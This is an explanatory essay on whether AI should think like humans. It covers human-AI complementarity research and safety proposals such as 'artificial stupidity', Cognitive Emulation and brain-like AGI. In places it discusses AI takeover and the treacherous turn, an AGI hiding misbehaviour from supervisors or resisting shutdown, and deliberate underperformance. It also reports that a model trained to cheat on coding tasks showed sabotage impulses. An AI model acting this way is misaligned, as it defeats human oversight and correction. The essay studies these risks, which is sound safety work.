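People overestimate how well they understand one another, so an AI that seems to think like a person might get more trust than it deserves. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among people who first had to explain the process in detail, the ratings were 3.22 and 3.03,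 which shows that most of the extra understanding people claimed to have of the judge was an illusion.

People seem to overestimate how well they understand others' decisions partly because they project their own reasoning onto others. Participants overestimated their understanding of a radiologist's decisions much less when they first described how they differed from the radiologist. Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test human-like AI, but their results suggest that people would overestimate their understanding of it too. A doctor who recognises the reasons an AI gives may stop checking whether it applied them properly.

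Keswani and colleagues' position therefore requires faithful reports as much as human-like reasoning. They accept that current language models often fail to give such reports and treat this as a research problem. Cousins and colleagues' model gives them by design, because the rules a user reads are the rules that produce the decision. But that model handles four or five facts about a patient, and nobody has shown how to do the same for a system that reads a full medical record.

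An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. People predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. AI judges did too, and explanations written after the answer helped them about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. An explanation can apparently help predict a model's next answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its last one. That may be enough for someone deciding when to use a model, but not for a hospital that has to show why it gave a kidney to one patient rather than another.

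### Being understood and being copied

An AI can predict how its user thinks without thinking the same way, and users may prefer that. In Keswani and colleagues' survey, more than half of the participants rated it essential or very desirable for an AI to correct biases they would be prone to. To do that, the AI has to predict those biases without sharing them.

Suppose a doctor gives less priority to patients who drink, but only at the end of a long shift, and would be embarrassed to learn of it. An AI trained to copy the doctor's choices would learn the habit, while one that understood the doctor would recognise it as a lapse. Keswani and colleagues want the second kind, so they specify reasoning "with sufficient time and information". Cousins and colleagues' model is also partly idealised, because it assumes that the patients' order doesn't matter and so can't reproduce a person who favours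 whichever patient comes first. They leave open whether an AI should follow the process people use or the one people would prefer to use.

Even people who want an AI to reason as they do may not need it to match them closely. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who must decide how much danger to accept to reach a patient. Medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less risk than they did. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to colleagues who put their own group first. If people judge AI the same way, a system could differ from its user in many respects and still be acceptable, as long as it never relied on a reason the user rules out.

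## When is it better for an AI to think differently from people?

An AI that reasons in a familiar way may be easier to accept, but it will tend to make mistakes where its users do. Keswani and colleagues argue for human-like reasoning but grant that an AI with a different approach can detect errors that people miss. Some human habits of thought may suit only human limits, and if so, a machine that copies them gives something up without benefiting.

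### Biases as answers to human limits

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an exact estimate. People gave higher estimates when the wheel landed on a high number, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this anchoring effect occurs because people start from the number they have just considered and adjust it, but stop too soon.

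Stopping soon can be sensible if thinking is costly. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, defend this view using resource-rational analysis, which asks how a mind would work if it made the best use of limited time and computing power. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe the method. Researchers specify the problem the mind has to solve, then the mental operations available and what each one costs. They work out which procedure maximises

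expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and try again.

Suppose, in a simplified example of anchoring with invented numbers, that the anchor is 40 points away from the right answer and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The penalty is 1 unit per point of error, plus 3 units per adjustment for a person or 0.1 for a fast machine.

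| Adjustments | Remaining error | Person's total cost | Machine's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 24.2 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 27.1 | 0.98 |

The person does best to stop after three adjustments, when the estimate is still 5 points too close to the anchor. The machine should make eight, which almost removes the bias. If engineers built the machine to match the person's estimate, it would keep an error that it could have mostly removed with very little extra computation.

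People behave partly as this account predicts. They adjust less under time pressure, when distracted and after drinking alcohol. Paying them for accuracy makes them adjust more if they supplied the anchor themselves, as when Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 212°F (100°C) and working down. When the experimenter supplies the anchor, payment has usually made no difference. Later experiments suggest that payment helps only if people know which way to adjust.

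These predictions matter because a theorist who is free to revise assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes could make almost any bias look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also report that in simple perceptual judgements, people gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires, which doesn't fit the theory neatly.

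*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) applies the same idea to human intelligence as a whole. People have short lives, one brain each, and no way to copy their knowledge directly into another brain. They therefore have to learn from little data, break problems into manageable parts, and teach one another. Machines often don't have these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about as much text as a person could speak in 5,000 years without a break. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest path in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

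The argument applies only where machines and people have different limits. Griffiths's example of a machine with limits like a person's is a space probe, which has little power and a slow link to Earth but must still act in time. Human-like shortcuts might suit it well. An assistant that has to learn a new user's habits from a few examples is similarly limited, at least in data.

### Biases that reflect the world

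Some biases may come more from people's environment than from the limits of their minds, and a machine in the same environment could have good reason to share them. Lieder and colleagues point out that anchors are often useful clues. If a friend asks whether a hotel costs more or less than $200 a night, the price probably isn't $15. People usually mention relevant numbers in such questions, so someone who leans towards $200 is using evidence. The habit fails in the laboratory because the experimenter deliberately chooses an irrelevant number.

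People ask an AI the same kinds of question they ask each other, so it should probably also adjust its estimates towards the numbers they mention, unless it can tell that those numbers are arbitrary. This may partly explain why Kraishan found strong anchoring in all seven language models he tested, although the models could also have learned it from human writing.

The gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads, is harder to classify. Lieder and Griffiths list it among the biases that researchers have explained by people's environment. A short calculation shows how experience might encourage it. Three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Two heads in a row appear in three of them (HHH, HHT and THH), while a head followed by a tail appears in four (HHT, HTH, HTT and THT). Someone who remembers only which patterns appeared in short sequences will have seen head-then-tail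 in more of them, even though the flip after a head is equally likely to go either way. That impression depends on the coin, but also on remembering short sequences instead of counting every flip, and a machine could easily count every flip.

Before copying a human bias, a developer would need to know what causes it and whether the AI operates under the same conditions. Psychologists still disagree about what causes many biases.

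### Errors that nobody catches

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients, and each gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), so the AI's answers could reveal most of the doctor's mistakes. If they make identical errors, both will be wrong on the same 20 questions, and the AI's answers could reveal none of the doctor's mistakes.

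For cases in between, the number of shared errors at these accuracies is 4 + 16κ, where κ is the error consistency introduced earlier.

| κ | Both wrong | They disagree | Right if someone always picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 88 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The more closely an AI matches the doctor's errors, the less useful it is as a check. But the last column is a best case. When errors are independent, the doctor and the AI disagree on 32 questions, and each is right on 16 of them. If the hospital settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, it gets 64 + 16 = 80 right on average, the same as the doctor alone. To do better, it has to know whom to believe or send the 32 disputed questions to a specialist.

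*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) worked out how far correlation between a person's and a network's answers limits the gain from combining them. The researchers had 145 people and five image-recognition networks name the objects in 4,800 distorted pictures. They combined the answers in pairs, using a statistical rule that accounted for each member's confidence. Their test of complementarity was strict, because a person paired with a network had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks.

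In their model, each member of a pair has an internal score for every label, and ρ is the correlation between the two members' scores. For two equally good members,

strength of the pair = strength of one member × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where strength means how clearly the right label stands out from the noise. Between a person and a network, ρ was about 0.4, which makes the pair about 20% stronger than either member. Between two people it was about 0.7, for a gain of only 8%. At a correlation of 1, the second member adds nothing.

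This is why a machine can be less accurate than a person and still be a better partner than a second person, provided the difference in accuracy is fairly small. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes added less than another human would have. Lower correlation between human and machine judgements allows a larger difference in accuracy, but there is a limit even at zero correlation. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and note that scientists who model human vision want the opposite.

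### Why difference is not enough

In most experiments, a person and an AI working together did not do better than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. In this second analysis, which they call *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations.

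| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but the better of the two working alone would have done better still. The second row for 2026 is based on only 171 results, because few studies measured the AI on its own.

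In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams gained when people were better than the AI (+0.46) and lost when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. People made the final decision in nearly all the studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that those who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, letting people make the final decision may reduce accuracy more as AI improves.

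In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions of the kind people face when they supervise AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

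The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. That is a sizeable opportunity for improvement, but they would have been right on 62.5% if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's. A second AI model would have added less, because its errors overlapped with Sonnet's more than people's did.

None of the methods they tried reliably beat the better single source. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and partner, even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had found a gain of just 0.4 points over AI alone. Their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so they could not use its confidence to decide when to ask a person.

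The overlap was worse when people saw the AI's suggestions. When raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% when they couldn't. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, but the pattern is worrying if people are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes, because reading its answers can lead them to make the same errors even if they started out thinking differently.

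People may also misjudge how independent the AI's judgment is from their own, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls correlation neglect. If a doctor and an AI have both relied on the same misleading scan, the doctor can easily mistake the AI's agreement for a second piece of evidence.

Human and AI forecasters can make very similar errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of real-world questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. They prove that someone who doesn't know how good an AI is is still guaranteed to benefit from it if its errors tend to run opposite to their own and its predictions track the truth to at least some minimum degree. When the errors run the same way, the guarantee requires a better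 AI or a less certain human. Telling the models to disagree, or to look for what others had missed, turned a positive correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts, so Byun and Wilder think developers may have to train models to supply what people lack.

### Where combinations do work

Medical diagnosis is one area where it clearly helps for AI systems to think differently from people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made systematically different errors. Diagnosis probably suits mixed groups well because a patient's symptoms have many wrong explanations, while a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If a person and an AI system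 reason very differently but name the same disease, they are unlikely to have done so by mistake.

People can also gain from working directly with an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o scored 71% alone and higher with a human partner, and the pattern of answers didn't fit with people simply copying the model.

It also helps if an AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is right. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate. When an adviser's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, people were more likely to outperform both the adviser and their own unaided judgment. On the hardest pictures in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, pairs reached 74.8% accuracy when the rule for combining their answers used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes,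 and 63.6% when it did neither.

Another option is to give people and AI different parts of a task instead of having both answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies that divided the work this way. They warn that this is only an association, since those studies may have differed in other ways.

### Does matching people cap ability?

In *Beneficial Misalignment* (March 2026), Brian Cheung, one of the researchers behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, argues that resemblance to people is a useful target only up to a point. While a machine is worse than people at a task, becoming more like them is a reasonable sign of progress. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well. But Cheung thinks that forcing a system to process information exactly as people do would cap it at the human level. He calls a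 useful departure from human thinking "beneficial misalignment".

His main example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The chance that a human would have played it was about 1 in 10,000. Commentators found it bizarre, but it helped AlphaGo win. Griffiths suggests that Go programs can seem so alien because people manage a long game by setting smaller goals, such as securing a corner, and look for such goals in an opponent's moves. A program with enough computing power doesn't need these goals and can choose a move because it slightly improves the program's chances many steps later.

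Move 37 shows that a good answer can be one that people would hardly ever give, though most moves that no expert would play are bad. AlphaGo could learn to distinguish the good unusual moves from the bad ones because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gave it millions of results to learn from. It began by imitating human players, but this didn't cap its ability because imitation wasn't its final goal, and it went on to improve by playing against itself.

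A human-like system could still outperform people, so the cap is not absolute. A program that reasoned exactly as a good chemist does, but a thousand times faster and without getting tired, would soon achieve more than the chemist. Four of the vision models described earlier recognised silhouettes more accurately than people while making human-like errors. The cap is more plausible when developers penalise every departure from human answers, because a correct answer that people would not have given then counts as a mistake. Systems unlike people can also learn well. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's study, the least human-like networks learned better than moderately human-like ones.

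Cheung makes an exception for models meant to explain the brain. Their purpose is to resemble it, so a less capable model that matches the brain may be more useful than a more capable one that doesn't. Researchers easily confuse explaining the brain with performing a task well. If a vision network stops predicting neurons' responses as it becomes more accurate, it has become a worse theory of the brain, even though it may be better at sorting photographs.

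### When results can be checked

Cheung would judge AI by whether it achieves the goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries. This test works best when someone can check the result without following the reasoning that led to it. Mathematics is now the clearest case. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In Tau Ceti, a project that uses Lean, people plan the work, AI systems write the proofs, and the kernel accepts or rejects them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it had already formulated the results fully in Lean. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

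The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it came from a mathematician's insight or from a search that nobody can follow. It also complements the system that wrote the proof almost ideally, in the sense of the doctor example, because the two work so differently that they are very unlikely to share an error. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass. They may also want a proof they can understand, which is a separate benefit from knowing that it is correct.

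Few decisions come with such a checker. Tests can catch many faults in a program, though not all. Users can't check a forecast for 2040 against the result for years, and choices like the kidney allocations discussed earlier never have a result to check. The weaker the check, the more users have to rely on the AI's reasoning, and the more it matters that they can follow it.

### Combining human-like and machine-like systems

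A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of reasoning for the whole system. Gonzalez and Malloy (2026), in *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, propose joining "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide, to "machine AI", which gets its power from optimisation on large amounts of data. They describe four ways to do this:

- **Embedding integration** aligns the representations of people and machines.
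- **Instruction encoding** uses machine AI to translate goals into a form that cognitive AI can work with.
- **Training agents** uses cognitive AI to produce human-like data that guides and trains machine AI.
- **Coevolving agents** lets the two kinds of AI adapt to each other over time.

Some researchers hope to build systems that people can interpret and that keep the scale and precision of machine learning. But some of their methods, such as aligning a machine's representations with people's or training it on human-like data, could also give the machine human errors. A person and a machine working together would then complement each other less, which would make the pair less useful.

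The proposal looks most promising if its two parts do different jobs. In the doctor's case, a cognitive model could predict which of the 100 patients the doctor is likely to misjudge, and a separate system that reasons differently could answer the questions. The hospital would then have some idea of whether to believe the doctor or the second system when they disagree. The selection rules tested by Shi and colleagues mostly failed to provide that information.

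## Would human limits and biases make powerful AI safer?

An AI that had to think like a person would probably never have found AlphaGo's Move 37. Some safety researchers would accept that limit, and a few would welcome it. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, might become far more capable than people and escape human control.

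A shop owner who gives a new employee the keys relies on three things. One person can carry off only so much in a night, the owner knows how employees tend to steal and locks up the cash, and most employees don't want to rob the shop. A human-like AI could be safe in any one of these ways without being safe in the others.

| Source of safety | Why it would help | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
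| Limited ability | The AI can't carry out a very harmful plan | More copies, faster hardware or outside help |
| Familiarity | People can predict how the AI will fail | Situations that no person has ever been in |
| Shared motives | The AI doesn't want to cause harm | The worse human motives, such as greed and spite |

### Limiting memory and speed

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose making AGI safer mostly by limiting its ability. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limit its performance to match a human's. They want an AGI that is no more capable than an average person, and they start by limiting its hardware.

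They estimate that the brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits, but they would allow an AGI far less, because a machine might store knowledge more compactly. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, since that is roughly enough for an offline copy of Wikipedia. The system's working memory would hold two or three items at a time, compared with about seven for a person. It would also have to wait before acting. Under Hick's law, which they suggest imitating, the time a person needs to choose among n equally likely options is

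time = a + b × log₂ n

where a and b are constants. If b is 0.2 seconds, going from two options to eight adds 0.4 seconds.

The storage limit now looks less useful, because the storage a system needs is a poor guide to its capability. Llama 3.1 70B, the model underlying Centaur, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter but is not superintelligent. Gemma 4 12B, which closely matched people on everyday reasoning, would fit into about 6 gigabytes if engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte.

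Trazzi and Yampolskiy see a similar problem with limiting speed. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, but evolution may not have found the most efficient methods, so an AGI could do more with each operation. Slower hardware also mainly addresses speed, and Bostrom points out that a system could surpass people by thinking better or by combining many smaller minds.

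The AGI might also buy computing power online or rewrite its own code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest writing a ban on self-modification into the code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder. They argue that the AGI could not talk someone into lifting the restrictions, because a system of at most human intelligence would not be persuasive enough. That argument seems weak, because fraudsters have only human intelligence and still persuade people to hand over their savings.

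The limits also have to be real, because a system that only hides what it can do, like Turing's machine that makes arithmetic mistakes on purpose, could stop hiding it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that fully specifying human limits to an AI is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, because it requires knowing which questions people can answer and what they would say. An AI that imitated human weaknesses perfectly would therefore have to be very capable.

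### Biases as safety measures

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also list 14 cognitive biases that could make an AGI safer. They explain the benefit of each in a sentence or two and report no experiments, so these benefits are best read as hypotheses.

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy claim that it would prevent an AGI from successfully planning a takeover, or a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its supervisors. But people who underestimate how long a kitchen renovation will take usually still finish it. The bias could even encourage an attempt an accurate planner would have judged hopeless, and a failed takeover could still do great damage. The bias would also spoil the AGI's useful plans, including any for testing other AI systems.

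Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. An AGI with this bias would favour doing nothing, or actions that don't change its surroundings, which should rule out many drastic plans. This helps when the present state is safe, but if the AGI runs a chemical plant and a tank is overheating, doing nothing is dangerous. And once an AGI has a great deal of control, that control is part of the status quo, so the same bias might lead it to resist being switched off.

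Confirmation bias leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that an AGI would use it to keep persuading itself that helping humans is worthwhile. But the bias protects any starting belief. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AGI is 80% sure that its users approve of what it is doing, and that a complaint is twice as likely if they disapprove. After three complaints, it should be only 33% sure. If confirmation bias makes it treat each complaint as only 1.1 times as likely if they disapprove, it will still be 75% sure. The bias is useful only if developers have already given the AGI the right beliefs. If they haven't, it makes the mistake harder to correct.

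The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them, is perhaps the most promising of the four biases. An AGI with this bias would behave much the same whether or not anyone was supervising it. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that someone is watching, when the true figure is 5%, it has more reason to behave. But fear of discovery matters only to an AGI that already wants to misbehave, and such an AGI might respond by hiding its actions more carefully. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest keeping the AGI from knowing that anyone is observing it, which would help supervisors catch bad intentions early, but this wouldn't work if the AGI always assumed it was being watched.

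Developers would also have to install each bias in the right direction and at the right strength. Kraishan's tests suggest this could be difficult, because the seven language models leaned the opposite way from people on four of the six biases.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases can cause irrational behaviour and that developers should add them with caution. They also concede that their design assumes the first AGI will be a neural-network emulation of the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may even conflict with letting developers correct the system. An AI this heavily restricted might not be generally intelligent. The approach also cannot produce a safe superintelligence, so it offers no protection once somebody builds one.

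### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company, relied more on familiarity. In February 2023 it proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach meant to produce AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted developers to be able to predict their systems' abilities and keep them within a human range. It thought building such systems would be much simpler than building an AGI with the right values, and hoped they could then help researchers with that harder problem.

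Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning. A cognitive emulation would contain as little Magic as possible, and its developers would keep track of where it was. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a system that has separate components, uses language models sparingly, and shows its steps in language that users can read and edit.

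An insurer checking a claim for a stolen bicycle could use a small language model to find the date and price in the customer's letter, ordinary code to compare them with the policy, and a second model to draft the reply. If the system wrongly rejects the claim, an employee can find the step that failed and fix it.

The emulation is "logical" rather than physical. In Marr's terms, Conjecture wanted to copy the human procedure, whatever carried it out. A neural network or an ordinary program could perform any step, as long as it gave the result a human mind logically would and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any code that lacks this protection.

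A brain emulation, or upload, would instead copy the physical workings of a particular person's brain. Conjecture points out that we would trust an upload for a quite different reason, which is that we trusted the person and the copying process, although the result would be as hard to understand as any brain. This argument relies largely on shared motives, since a faithful copy should care about what the person cared about. It weakens if engineers have to simplify the brain to run it on a computer, because at some point the result is no longer that person.

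Conjecture claims that we know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well and how badly it tends to fail elsewhere. It therefore proposed a test for its own systems: cognitive emulations should be able to replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Conjecture does not claim that people are inherently aligned, or that a human mind would hold up through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

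### Objections to Cognitive Emulation

The chess example supports Conjecture's case less than it seems to. A reasonably good player commented that strong moves come mostly from an intuition that players can't explain, plus a little looking ahead, and that DeepMind's program AlphaZero seemed to play the same way. Conjecture counts much of human intuition as Magic. It may therefore be impossible for a system both to play chess for human reasons and to consist only of parts we understand.

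There is a similar tension over motives. Conjecture wanted systems to be as safe as humans for the same reasons that humans are, but it also expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires. Many people could poison a reservoir but don't, because the idea horrifies them. Without that feeling, a cognitive emulation's safety would depend on its limits and its user's intentions. Conjecture accepted much of this, saying that success would replace the risk of an AI pursuing the wrong goals with the risk of people misusing an obedient one.

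Conjecture also said that we have plenty of experience building safe and beneficial systems with human-level ability. Two forum users, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023), asked for examples in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, citing an objection by the AI safety writer Wei Dai. Dai argued that we don't know how to build such systems, since company leaders and even AI safety organisations were racing to develop more powerful AI. Conjecture had withheld technical details because of that race. Another commenter replied that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. Both points seem right. Institutions can learn to control dangers that recur for decades, but they have done worse at restraining a race for power, the problem that matters most here.

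Even if one human-like system were safe, many fast copies of it might not be. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of human thinking every year. One critic wrote that a single emulation at human speed offers an employer little more than hiring a person would, while a thousand fast ones would be a completely different kind of system that someone would still have to align. The main reason to expect safety was our experience of people, which doesn't cover that case. Leahy conceded part of the point in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He expected that changing a few variables could make a cognitive emulation superhuman, and thought this would be fatal. The safety case therefore assumed a responsible user who would leave those variables alone.

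Other critics doubted that a system with deliberate limits could compete with one without them. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI was slower. One commenter liked the idea but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning might become catastrophically dangerous within about five. According to a former intern at Conjecture, the company never meant to compete on equal terms and assumed that international rules would stop anyone from building unsafe rivals. That answers the objection, but safety would then depend largely on the rules, and governments that could enforce them would already have removed a large part of the danger.

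Leahy promised a post answering the forum users' questions within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter was still asking whether it would appear. In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the programme as a way of writing better software. "Cognitive software" would follow the sort of instructions you can write on a sheet of paper for an intern but can't yet write as ordinary code. Leahy and Alfour argue that developers should be able to test such software part by part, which they can't do with a neural network. Cognitive Emulation itself became the last of the roadmap's five phases.

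In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit working to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The move fits the criticism about competition, since it puts rules first.

### Human-like learning without human motives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes regards brain-like AI as a threat. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes argues that human intelligence depends mainly on one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody knows how it works, but Byrnes expects someone to work it out or invent something similar, and thinks this will lead to AGI and then superintelligence. Byrnes also considers the algorithm more powerful than language models, which is disputable, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that claim.

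Learning like a person doesn't make a system care about people. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning system from its steering system. The steering system supplies innate drives, such as hunger and the wish for company, which shape what a person learns to want. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would have to replace the steering system with a reward function. If they chose the wrong one, the AGI could learn as well as a person and still not care whether anyone lived or died. Byrnes considers choosing the right one an unsolved problem.

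One possible solution is "social-instinct AGI", which would have something like the drives behind human compassion. The previous year's edition of *My AGI safety research* describes reverse-engineering those instincts as Byrnes's main project. The alternative is "controlled AGI", whose developers would try to control its motives without making them human.

Social-instinct AGI relies on sharing human motives, not human errors. It could answer the Linda problem correctly and still care about people. But people also seek status and revenge and favour their own group, so developers would have to decide which instincts to leave out. They would also be relying on compassion in a mind that could copy itself or think much faster than any person, and nobody has seen how compassion would work in such a mind.

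A critic also warned Byrnes that an AI that reasoned like a person about everything, not just values, might do something catastrophically stupid, as people sometimes do. For example, an inventor could design a cheap fusion generator for the garage without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Byrnes replied that no AI could foresee everything, and that developers could aim for the caution of unusually careful people. The critic answered that a system's ability to notice subtle dangers has to grow with its ability to build things. If so, the human limits that make a takeover harder could also stop a well-meaning AI from noticing that its inventions are dangerous.

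### AI assistants as human characters

AI assistants already behave in surprisingly human ways, although nobody copied a brain to build them. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to bring snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this behaviour by proposing that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, because this helps it predict text. In their account, further training then brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users interact with.

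If this is right, familiarity can help even with systems nobody fully understands. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms and adding good examples of AI characters to the training text. Conjecture held that language models use logic entirely different from human thinking. The two views are compatible, because an assistant can behave like people without sharing their cognitive structure. But a longer version of *The persona selection model* compares the language model to an actor or author. On that comparison, knowing the character well lets us predict the model only while it stays in character.

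The character may also be bad. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also showed impulses towards sabotage and a desire for world domination. The proposed explanation is that cheating implied a malicious personality, and the model adopted that personality's other traits too. People also often expect someone who cheats at work to be dishonest elsewhere, so in this case generalising as people do made the model less safe.

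## Does matching human biases count as alignment?

Whether an AI that makes the same mistakes as its user counts as aligned with that user depends on what alignment aims at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a widely used list of six possible aims, which differ in what they imply about whether an AI should match a human bias.

| Target | What the AI does | Effect on a human bias |
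|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Keeps it if the instruction contains it |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Keeps it if it shaped the intention |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Keeps it |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Corrects it |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Corrects it if it harms the user |
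| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines this | Depends on whether the user or society endorses it |

Keswani and colleagues give an example in which matching a person's choices differs from matching their stated values. A hiring manager says that varied education matters but gives much more weight to degrees from elite universities when choosing candidates.

Suppose the manager asks an AI for a shortlist of ten people with varied education. An AI that takes the request literally could pick graduates in ten different subjects, all from elite universities. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted. An AI that follows the manager's intention would look beyond the elite universities.

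Intentions can also be biased or unfinished. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that instructions, intentions and preferences may all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to an AI before they have worked out what they want. One cause is present bias, a preference for quick results over slower planning. If the manager hasn't yet decided what the job needs, there is no settled intention for the AI to follow, and a polished list of elite graduates may shape everything the manager thinks afterwards.

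An AI aligned with revealed preferences would favour elite degrees because the manager does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links alignment with revealed preferences to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still rely heavily on preferences, such as those revealed by clicks, although a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough.

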